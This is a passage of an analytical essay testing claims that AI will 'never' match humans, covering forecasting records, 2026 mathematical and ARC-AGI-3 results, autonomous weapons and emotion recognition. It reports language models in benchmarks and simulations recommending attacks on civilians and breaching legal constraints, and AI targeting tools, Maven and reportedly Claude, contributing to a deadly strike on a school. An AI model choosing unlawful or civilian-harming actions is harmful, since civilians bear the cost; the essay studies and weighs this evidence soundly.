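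That conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a spreadsheet column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the person was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in 2014, so it appears in two well-known papers.

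When the groups are sorted correctly, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, and people who expect human-level AI soon are presumably more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and other errors, and the median date stayed at 2030. The wide spread of dates was the better reason to distrust these predictions, and it did not result from the spreadsheet error.

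A survey gives a fairer test than a collection of published predictions, because it includes people who would never have published one. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked their median answers against events up to 2023 and found no bias in either direction. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

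When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

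Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. The wording of the question also mattered. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every *occupation* it was 2138. If a change of wording can move the median by 77 years, an expert's "never" may also have little basis.

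The good result for 2016 also has the problem described at the start. By 2023 Alexander could tell whether a forecast for 2020 had been too early, but a forecast for 2066 could only have been proved wrong by a machine reaching the milestone sooner. One milestone was proving theorems that could appear in top mathematics journals. The 2016 forecast for it was 2066, and in 2022 the researchers revised it to 2037.

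### What happened in 2026

AI reached that milestone by October 2026. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The same day, it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a computer cannot originate anything, unless originating means more than producing an idea nobody had before.

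In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Fourteen years earlier, in 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it to illustrate how hard it is to forecast a new insight. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close.

Successes, like failures, should be compared with the number of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model behind the 722 manuscripts had attempted about 4,000 problems. It made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is astonishing for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but it does not show that AI can now solve any problem in mathematics.

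AI's abstract reasoning improved even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a player has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. On either figure, a claim in March that models could not yet do this would have been correct at the time but out of date by the end of the year.

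Critics have good reasons to be careful with test scores. Mitchell warns that researchers name tests after the skill they hope to measure, so a high score on a "reading comprehension" test sounds like proof of comprehension. Landgrebe and Smith cite a newer programming benchmark built partly from code that was not public. Leading models first scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on an older benchmark, though Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new tasks were also harder. They predict that constantly updated tests will show that machines can't handle what was not in their training data.

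ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that prediction to the extent that its environments were new to the models. The mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, because a model could not have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The model might still have combined known techniques to find the proof, but mathematicians do that too.

A claim that machines will never do something is wrong once a machine does it, even if the achievement brings machines no closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus criticised the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that every improvement is a step along a continuous path to human-level AI. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards landing on the moon. Their argument is a fair warning to anyone who thinks that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI will soon be able to do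 everything, but it doesn't defend the claim that machines would never prove such a theorem.

The results of 2026 don't refute every claim that machines will never do something. They don't affect Turing's theorem about halting programs or Searle's argument about understanding. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for machines, because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas even experienced officers disagree about when an attack is proportionate. But the results do show how quickly machines can do what they previously couldn't. The first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came eight months after its launch, while the governments discussing autonomous weapons have given themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord. If negotiators base a treaty on what machines can't do when the talks begin, it may be out of date before anyone signs it.

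## Testing the claim against present systems

Researchers can test only the AI systems that exist. When those systems fail at a task, the failure shows that AI cannot do it yet. That failure supports the claim that AI will never do it only if there is a reason why the obstacle is permanent.

Another, more basic problem is that the 2025 and 2026 tests on weapons mostly measure something easier than the task in dispute, and those on emotion recognition often measure a different task.

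### Recognising a target

In their 2022 article *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller break the rule of distinction into the separate things an attacker has to recognise. Suppose a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition.

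Some tests measure only whether a model can find people and vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available models on military scenes seen from the air and from the ground. It groups cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class because it was designed to evaluate models trained on civilian images. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a model could get a perfect score without telling a bus from a tank. The study also puts all people in one class.

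*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) goes further, with 18 classes of military vehicle, including several kinds of tank. Most of its images from public sources are sharp, with the vehicle in the middle, while those from the war in Ukraine are low-resolution crops from video. A classifier that does well on the public images may do badly on the Ukrainian ones, which are closer to what a weapon's sensors would record. Even the Ukrainian images are a limited test, since frames from the same few videos show similar surroundings.

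The clearest comparison with people is an old one. The Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. A fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions. Still, the drop shows that average accuracy gives a commander little idea of how well the system will work on a particular day.

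These figures are good evidence that Maven was worse than analysts at the time, but poor evidence about what machines can ever do, because better sensors and more pictures of snow might solve the problem. Camouflage may be harder to overcome. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An enemy will keep inventing new disguises, so this problem won't go away as the problem with bad weather might. But disguises also fool people, so even a permanent difficulty with camouflage would not be a limit specific to machines.

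### Legal judgment in written scenarios

Researchers can give language models the facts in words and so test their decisions separately from their perception. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In January and February 2026 they asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to mark the answers.

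The score is how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop, and so perhaps on a weapon without a data link, scored between 31.0% and 38.5%.

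Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints violated fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations happened because the model failed to identify the relevant rule. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, so these errors are probably not permanent.

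There are two reasons to be careful with the 92%. First, the marking may be unreliable. When Li and colleagues checked the three marking models against human experts on 27 scenarios, the models agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases. They therefore disagreed with the experts about as often as the best model committed violations, although a majority vote may have removed some of these disagreements. All three markers were also among the nine models being marked. Second, no soldiers took the test, so nobody knows whether an experienced officer would do better or worse than 92%. The study of officers by Statman and colleagues suggests that officers would dispute some of the checklists on proportionality.

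Li and colleagues then tested the models with missing or conflicting information. They gave each recommendation a second score, from 0 to 1, for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the sentences in a scenario, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the facts with conflicting reports lowered it to 0.48. Some models fell back on comparing troop numbers, and others picked one of the conflicting reports and ignored the rest. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification.

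This supports Human Rights Watch's worry about situations that designers did not anticipate, but less directly than it seems to, because the second score measures tactics and does not show that the models broke the law more often when they knew less. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models are "not yet ready" for unsupervised tactical decisions, and call their results a snapshot of early 2026. They give no reason why later models must have the same weakness.

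Toby Drinkall's simulations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* gave older models more freedom. Three models played opposing nations through 90 simulated crises, choosing actions turn by turn. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. They also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. The average on Drinkall's scale of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

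LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. If machines were inherently unable to respect distinction, it would be odd for one to break the rule almost four times as often as another. Drinkall concludes only that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. He does not claim to have measured the models against correct answers, or to predict how versions adapted for an army would behave.

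### Compared with whom?

Is 92% good enough? That depends on the standard, and people who argue about autonomous weapons often leave it unstated.

No system or army will ever be perfect, and the law's "reasonable military commander" test does not demand perfection. Someone who says that machines can never comply with the law therefore has to mean that they will never match a competent soldier, and anyone who says they will kill more civilians has to compare them with actual soldiers.

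Trabucco and Heller argue that optimists and pessimists alike neglect this second comparison, discussing what machines can do but hardly ever examining how well soldiers obey the same rules. In their most telling case, a group of women and girls in Afghanistan was cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. American soldiers took them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass rather than wearing them, and took the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

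Psychologists can explain some of the mistakes soldiers make in identifying targets. Heat, noise, lack of sleep and above all fear make people worse at identifying what they see. Gunners tend to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile because they expect to meet the enemy. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns too. A machine does not get tired or afraid, and Trabucco and Heller think this gives it an inherent advantage.

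Their statistics prove less than they appear to, because they are shares of losses rather than error rates. Misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, they write, and friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often soldiers identified people and vehicles correctly. The Gulf War figure is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight of the vehicles.

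Machines are also less free of bias than Trabucco and Heller suggest. They write that an autonomous weapon will not assume a vehicle is military just because it expects to find the enemy. But a system that learns from examples picks up expectations from them. If most of the trucks in its training footage were military, it will lean towards classifying the next one as military. The models in WARBENCH that relied heavily on troop numbers when they lacked other facts behaved rather like a soldier with tunnel vision.

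Some critics reject the comparison itself, and Heller answers several of them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Bo calls it "problematic" to compare how well humans and weapons comply with the law. Schwarz and Renic say that a "side-by-side comparison is not productive" for the moral and legal debate, though Heller notes that they sometimes seem to make one when they insist that real autonomous weapons do worse than the imagined ones. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, defends the critics by arguing that the law was written with human abilities and limits in mind.

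I think the critics are partly right, because an army can train, discipline and prosecute a soldier, and a test of how well a system distinguishes civilians from combatants doesn't measure that. But the prediction that machines will do more harm to civilians than human soldiers do is a comparison, so it needs evidence about both. A critic who refuses to compare them has to give up both the prediction and any support from the failure rates of present systems.

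Even a fair comparison of error rates could mislead. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks and a machine does so in 2. If an army carries out 100 attacks with soldiers but would carry out 1,000 with machines, wrongful attacks would rise from 4 to 20, even though the error rate is halved. A machine's errors may also be less independent, because every copy of the software has the same flaw.

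Taking actual soldiers as the standard is also dangerous because an army with a poor record sets a low bar. Human Rights Watch warned in June 2026 that the protection of civilians may gradually weaken as states accept less human judgment. The law counters this somewhat by requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions. Trabucco and Heller infer from this that a state with a weapon that spares more civilians would be obliged to use it. Shoker and Dorsey, who are much more critical of military AI, agree that technology can raise the legal standard by making new precautions feasible.

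### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 should, in theory, have supplied evidence that laboratory tests cannot. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system. He said it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to attack. Maven advised people and did not fire anything, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

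*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Shoker and Dorsey put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. They add that the conflict-monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. Nobody can turn that number into an error rate for Maven, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same war without it.

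One attack on the first morning has received more scrutiny than the rest. At least two missiles hit an elementary school and the pharmacy next to it in Minab, killing at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Four months after the attack, the US government had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

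Reporters have since pieced together several failures:

- The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
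- The software for developing targets displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Maven recommended the site as a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision.
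- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

People who know about the events disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti (2026) that humans were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked alongside Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest and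 does not directly create targets.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the machine's fault. If Maven recommended the school because a database listed it as a naval building, a human analyst using the same database might well have done the same, and we can't infer from the strike whether software can tell a school from a base. But Maven also made it possible to process targets so quickly that there was little time to recheck them, so it may have contributed to the deaths even if every part of it worked as designed.

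To separate these contributions, investigators would need to give teams with and without Maven the same database and deadline, then count the civilian sites each team selected. They would also need to know which of Maven's recommendations officers had rejected. Armies rarely publish such records. Journalists usually learn about a strike because it went wrong, and they hear about it from officials, companies and campaigners who each have an interest in who is blamed.

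Experiments can give better evidence on this point. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study called "Black Box Warfare", in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting aid. Participants tended to distrust the aid, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage, although many critics fear that people will defer to such systems. They distrusted it less when its advice came with explanations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft before and after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, how confident it was and whether it was correct, so they could tell which of these led participants to change their minds.

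Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a day with 1,000 targets. The Israeli result may not hold when officers have seconds to decide and commanders want more targets, but it is evidence against the assumption in some accounts of Minab that people always defer to machines.

The Minab attack is weak evidence that AI can never obey the law of war, because armies can connect their databases and heed warnings, even if they often fail to. It is much better evidence that armies will use AI to go faster than they can check.

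### Labelling a face and knowing a feeling

Opponents of emotion recognition point to an obstacle that is more likely to be permanent. Sharma explains that campaigners for a European Union ban argued that the technology relies on "Basic Emotion Theory", which holds that each emotion has a uniform physical expression. They called the task unachievable. One of the main sources for this objection is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues.

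Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied substantially between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. A scowl could also mean that someone was concentrating or had heard a bad joke.

This finding is weaker than the slogan that faces reveal nothing, but an invented example shows why it is still damaging. Suppose that people are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 30% of angry moments and 10% of all others. In 1,000 moments, there will be 15 scowls from people who are angry and 95 from people who are not. A program that detects every scowl and reports anger each time will be right in 15 of 110 cases, or about 14%, and will miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. A better camera would not change these numbers, because the program already detects every scowl.

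Developers often report much higher accuracy because they measure how often a program agrees with human observers. They show pictures to the observers, collect labels such as "angry", and train the program to predict the labels. A program that agrees with the observers 95% of the time has learned how people describe faces, but it will tend to repeat their mistakes about whether the person in the picture was angry. The company Faception, which claims to detect terrorists and clever people from a facial image, calls its method "objective like blood testing". But laboratories can check a blood test against an independent measurement, and an observer's label is not an independent measurement of a feeling.

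In a later study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to label faces in about six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in the same kinds of situation, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of these associations were preserved across twelve regions of the world. This is evidence against the view that expressions vary too much between cultures to mean anything. But the network had learned its labels from human raters, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos how they felt, so the study could not show whether the expressions matched their feelings.

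Language models have since done well on emotional intelligence tests that don't use faces. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. Typical questions describe a situation and ask what someone in it would feel or should do. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people who had taken the tests in earlier studies. This is a problem for Human Rights Watch's 2012 argument that only a being with emotions can understand what others feel, unless one thinks the models have emotions. But the tests' designers decided which answers were correct, so the scores again measure agreement with observers. The models were also given the relevant facts in each description, whereas a soldier looking at a street has to work out which facts matter.

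As with "criminality", a real test needs a measurement that does not come from looking at faces, such as asking people at the time what they feel. Even this would be imperfect, because people sometimes misreport their feelings. A program could improve at labelling for years without anyone learning how it would do on such a test.

### From a result to "never"

If different feelings produced identical facial expressions, even better software could not tell them apart from the face alone, and critics would have the right kind of reason to say "never". But that reason would not apply to a program that also had access to the conversation and to information about what had just happened.

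Most of the reasons given for "never" in the case of weapons are different, because they describe problems that somebody might fix, such as trouble with bad weather, rules that a model overlooks and databases that don't connect. Anyone who uses them to support "never" assumes that nobody will fix them, which is risky given the recent speed of progress on other tests.

Successful test results need to be interpreted as carefully as failures. If a future model made no mistakes on 136 scenarios like those in WARBENCH, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 13,000 targets, that rate would produce roughly 280 mistakes. This calculation treats the scenarios as independent draws from the cases the model will meet, but an intelligent enemy will try to make the war differ from the test. A perfect score would refute the claim that no machine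 can handle those scenarios, but it would not show that the model was safe to use.

A lack of test results supports neither a manufacturer's claim that its system protects civilians nor a campaigner's claim that no system ever will. Trabucco and Heller wrote in 2022 that systematic comparison of soldiers and machines was "completely absent", and none of the tests described here compares them on the hardest part of distinction, telling a fighter without a uniform from a farmer with a sickle. Shoker and Dorsey make a similar complaint about the targeting tools already in use, which armies deployed without transparent testing.

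## Asking whether the ban depends on the claim

A ban might still be justified even if nobody can show that AI will never do something, because many advocates have other reasons for it. To find out whether an advocate does, it helps to ask whether they would drop the ban if the system performed perfectly tomorrow.

An advocate who would drop the ban if the technology became good enough has a contingent argument, while one who would keep it however well the technology performed has an in-principle argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew nearly the same line in 2018, when it separated objections to autonomous weapons based on the limits of technology from "ethical objections that are independent of technological capability". The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker quotes this in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* and observes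 that opponents of the weapons increasingly rely on the ethical objections.

Anyone who uses the test has to say what the system is perfect at. Suppose a perfect weapon is one whose every attack obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. Some worries would remain. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Flawless targeting might make the arms race worse, since states would have more reason to compete for a weapon that works. But these are predictions about how states will behave, and evidence about states could still refute them.

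The same question is useful in the other two cases. If software could read every worker's feelings correctly, that would resolve the scientific doubts about emotion recognition, but someone who objects to the intrusion would want the ban even more. Proof that people could control a superintelligence would meet only one of the two conditions in the 2025 call for a prohibition, since the other is public support.

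### An argument that may expire

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Sauer agree that machines fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. They think "civilian" depends too much on context to translate into software, whether programmers write the rules or the software learns from examples. Yet they advise campaigners to stop leading with this argument because of the "possible expiration date on its validity". They consider it unlikely, but possible, that machines will acquire the equivalent of a commander's common sense. Opponents of a ban already raise this possibility, which leaves campaigners arguing about hypothetical technology.

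Campaigners won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions largely by showing that these weapons strike civilians and soldiers alike, and the campaign against autonomous weapons adopted the same argument. Unlike a buried mine, however, targeting software might get better at distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

Rosert and Sauer also object on moral grounds. Opposing machines because they will kill civilians seems to imply that it is acceptable for them to kill soldiers, which Rosert and Sauer reject. They would base the case on human dignity and on the principle that humans should always make the decision to kill.

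Some of this is advice about persuasion. They cite a 2018 poll in which 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI, and they expect dignity to appeal to people because the public's reaction is "mostly visceral". Someone judging whether a ban is justified should set this advice aside, because a popular argument can still be unsound.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, also wants a ban but gives nearly the opposite advice. She finds arguments about what machines can do the most convincing and would appeal to dignity only alongside other arguments. She is also more confident that machines will keep failing, because she thinks obeying the law of war requires a moral agent that cares about people, and she doubts that a machine could ever be one. Which argument to lead with therefore depends partly on how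 likely one thinks the "never" claim is to be true.

### What the dignity argument claims

The basic idea is that nobody should die in an attack unless a human has considered that person's life and decided to take it. An autonomous weapon selects its victims without that decision and so, on this view, treats them as objects.

The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro gives the idea a legal basis in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them at all. He argues that the right to due process in a trial includes the right to have people consider the evidence and ask whether the rule fits the case. A computer that delivered verdicts would not provide this, however accurate it was. He thinks the law of war similarly requires a combatant to deliberate about the lives at stake, not just to sort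 people correctly into fighters and civilians.

Asaro's case for a ban does not depend on the claim that machines will always perform worse than humans. He argues that an automated process needs human review before it uses lethal force, "even if measurably better than human performance". He adds that the reviewer must have training, information and time, and warns that someone who only approves a list of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". By that standard, an army can fail to respect its victims even with a human formally in charge.

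Christof Heyns raised the dignity objection at the United Nations in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. As Sharkey explains, he held that the victim of a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He also thought that the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch quotes him as saying that nothing can justify deploying such weapons, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate".

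The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, supports a ban although he thinks part of the "never" claim is wrong. He concludes that it "appears incorrect" to say autonomous weapons will never reliably distinguish military from nonmilitary targets, because warships, tanks and combat aircraft are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, especially at sea or in the air.

Sparrow starts instead from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. An attack should express an attitude towards the person it is aimed at. If a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to have any attitude towards that person.

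He then raises a difficulty for his own argument. Perhaps the officer who launches the robot does the killing, and the robot is only a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know who will die, and a soldier who lays a mine can't know. If both can still respect their victims, so can the officer who launches a robot.

Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. He argues that most people see sending a robot to kill in a similar way, and that this is enough to justify a treaty. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

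This version of the argument would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly, but it might not hold if public opinion changed. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries in which 56% opposed developing and using the weapons, and 34% of all respondents gave the reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. If people got used to the weapons, as they have to many others, Sparrow would lose much of his evidence.

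Dignity arguments may also contain an impossibility claim. Human Rights Watch, for example, claims that inanimate machines cannot comprehend the value of a life. Better targeting would not refute this, but the objection would no longer apply if engineers built a machine that was a genuine moral agent, and Sparrow makes an exception for such machines.

### Is dignity too vague, and is ordinary war any better?

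Writers use "dignity" in conflicting ways. Sharkey notes that people describe concentration camp prisoners as robbed of their dignity, and also as having a dignity that nobody could take away. She resolves this puzzle by separating a worth that every human has from kinds of dignity that people can lose, but many writers don't say which they mean. When a South Korean university was threatened with a boycott, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". The promise clearly covered autonomous weapons, but Sharkey points out that nobody can tell what else it covered. It might have ruled out all military research, any research in which AI replaces meaningful human control, or only research on weapons that don't conform to the law of war.

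Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, including "civilian" and "proportionality". This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject dignity only because it is vague. But people who disagree about proportionality still agree on extreme cases, such as destroying a full hospital to kill one soldier, while they disagree about whether killing by machine violates dignity. Baker complains in The Strategy Bridge that he has seen only "strong assertions" and no convincing explanation of how a machine violates dignity in a way that other weapons do not.

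That comparison is the more serious problem. A soldier killed by artillery also dies without anyone having considered him as an individual. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose work Sharkey discusses, accepts that autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but remotely controlled missiles and drones can do the same.

Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the victim whether a human decided, and quote Asaro's statement that deaths without such a decision are "meaningless and arbitrary". But the same seems to apply to many deaths from artillery. Rosert and Sauer put more weight on what happens to the society that does the killing. They argue that if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, the society may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This could well be true, but it is a prediction about societies that needs its own evidence.

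An advocate could instead accept the comparison and condemn the other weapons as well. Sparrow notes that the comparison might make people more uncomfortable with mines and long-range missiles rather than less uncomfortable with robots. That position is consistent, but it leads to a much larger ban than the campaign wants.

Baker adds that armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control, so after a killing, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a human made the decision. He concedes that a secret violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. This practical difficulty is a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce the ban, but it does not affect the moral argument.

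### What if the machines would save lives?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because they can take more risks to identify a target before firing. Suppose that human soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. Someone who would still ban the weapons because of how the decision to kill is made appears to accept the deaths of 40 more civilians, who also have dignity.

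Asaro replies that this compares the wrong things. If software can tell civilians from fighters better than any human, the army can give a soldier the software's advice and let the soldier decide. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that remote-controlled weapons can use comparable targeting technology and keep their operators out of danger. If soldiers with the software's advice would also kill 60 civilians, the ban causes no additional deaths.

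This is a good reply to studies that compare machines with unaided soldiers, but it won't work in every case. Soldiers may reject correct advice, and the Israeli officers in the "Black Box Warfare" study tended to distrust their targeting aid. Remote control also needs a communications link and enough time to use it. If the advised soldiers would kill 70 civilians, ten more civilians die under the ban than without it, and its supporters have to say whether the ban is worth those deaths.

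Sparrow rejects the assumption that a weapon is acceptable once it does better than soldiers. He argues that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three. He is right about deliberate killing, but it is less clear that a commander is negligent for choosing the method expected to kill the fewest civilians.

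Sparrow also considers a report that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's ground operations, which were more destructive. He calls such consent coerced, because both options threaten people who may have no responsibility for the war, but he allows that the preference may be rational. Their preference is still relevant to which option treats them less badly, though it certainly doesn't amount to permission.

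Some advocates would keep the ban however many lives the weapons could save, and they have to defend the loss of those lives. Others would stop supporting the ban if the number were large enough, so how well the machines perform does matter to their case.

### Who would answer for an unlawful attack?

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a group of civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that in most cases nobody would be criminally responsible. The weapon has no intentions, so it cannot be guilty, and punishing it would mean nothing. The commander did not order the attack. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but the weapon's attack may not count as a crime, because the weapon has no guilty mind. The programmer neither intended the attack nor foresaw it. Victims could try to sue, but in the United States the government and its weapons contractors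 have broad immunity. Human Rights Watch doubts that many states would set up a fund to compensate victims without proof of fault, and it argues that money alone would not assign blame.

Advocates usually list the accountability argument separately from the claim that machines will break the law. But if a weapon never attacked anyone unlawfully, there would be no unlawful attack to answer for, and Heyns explicitly assumes that errors would still happen. The argument therefore depends mostly on machines breaking the law, although outperforming soldiers would not be enough to defeat it. So it helps to ask the question about both a perfect weapon and one that is merely better than soldiers.

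States could also change the law. Human Rights Watch calls the obstacles to accountability "insurmountable", but it suggests that a treaty banning the weapons could hold anyone who violates it responsible for what the weapon does. If states can write that rule for people who use the weapon illegally, they could write a similar one for commanders who use it legally. Some commanders would call it unfair to punish them for something they couldn't foresee, but a prosecutor could answer that they chose to use an unpredictable weapon.

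Sparrow had made this argument in earlier work but came to suspect that it depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. Some of the weapons in early development seemed to him to have no agency. If so, they only carry out the intentions of whoever launches them.

### Would such a weapon already be illegal?

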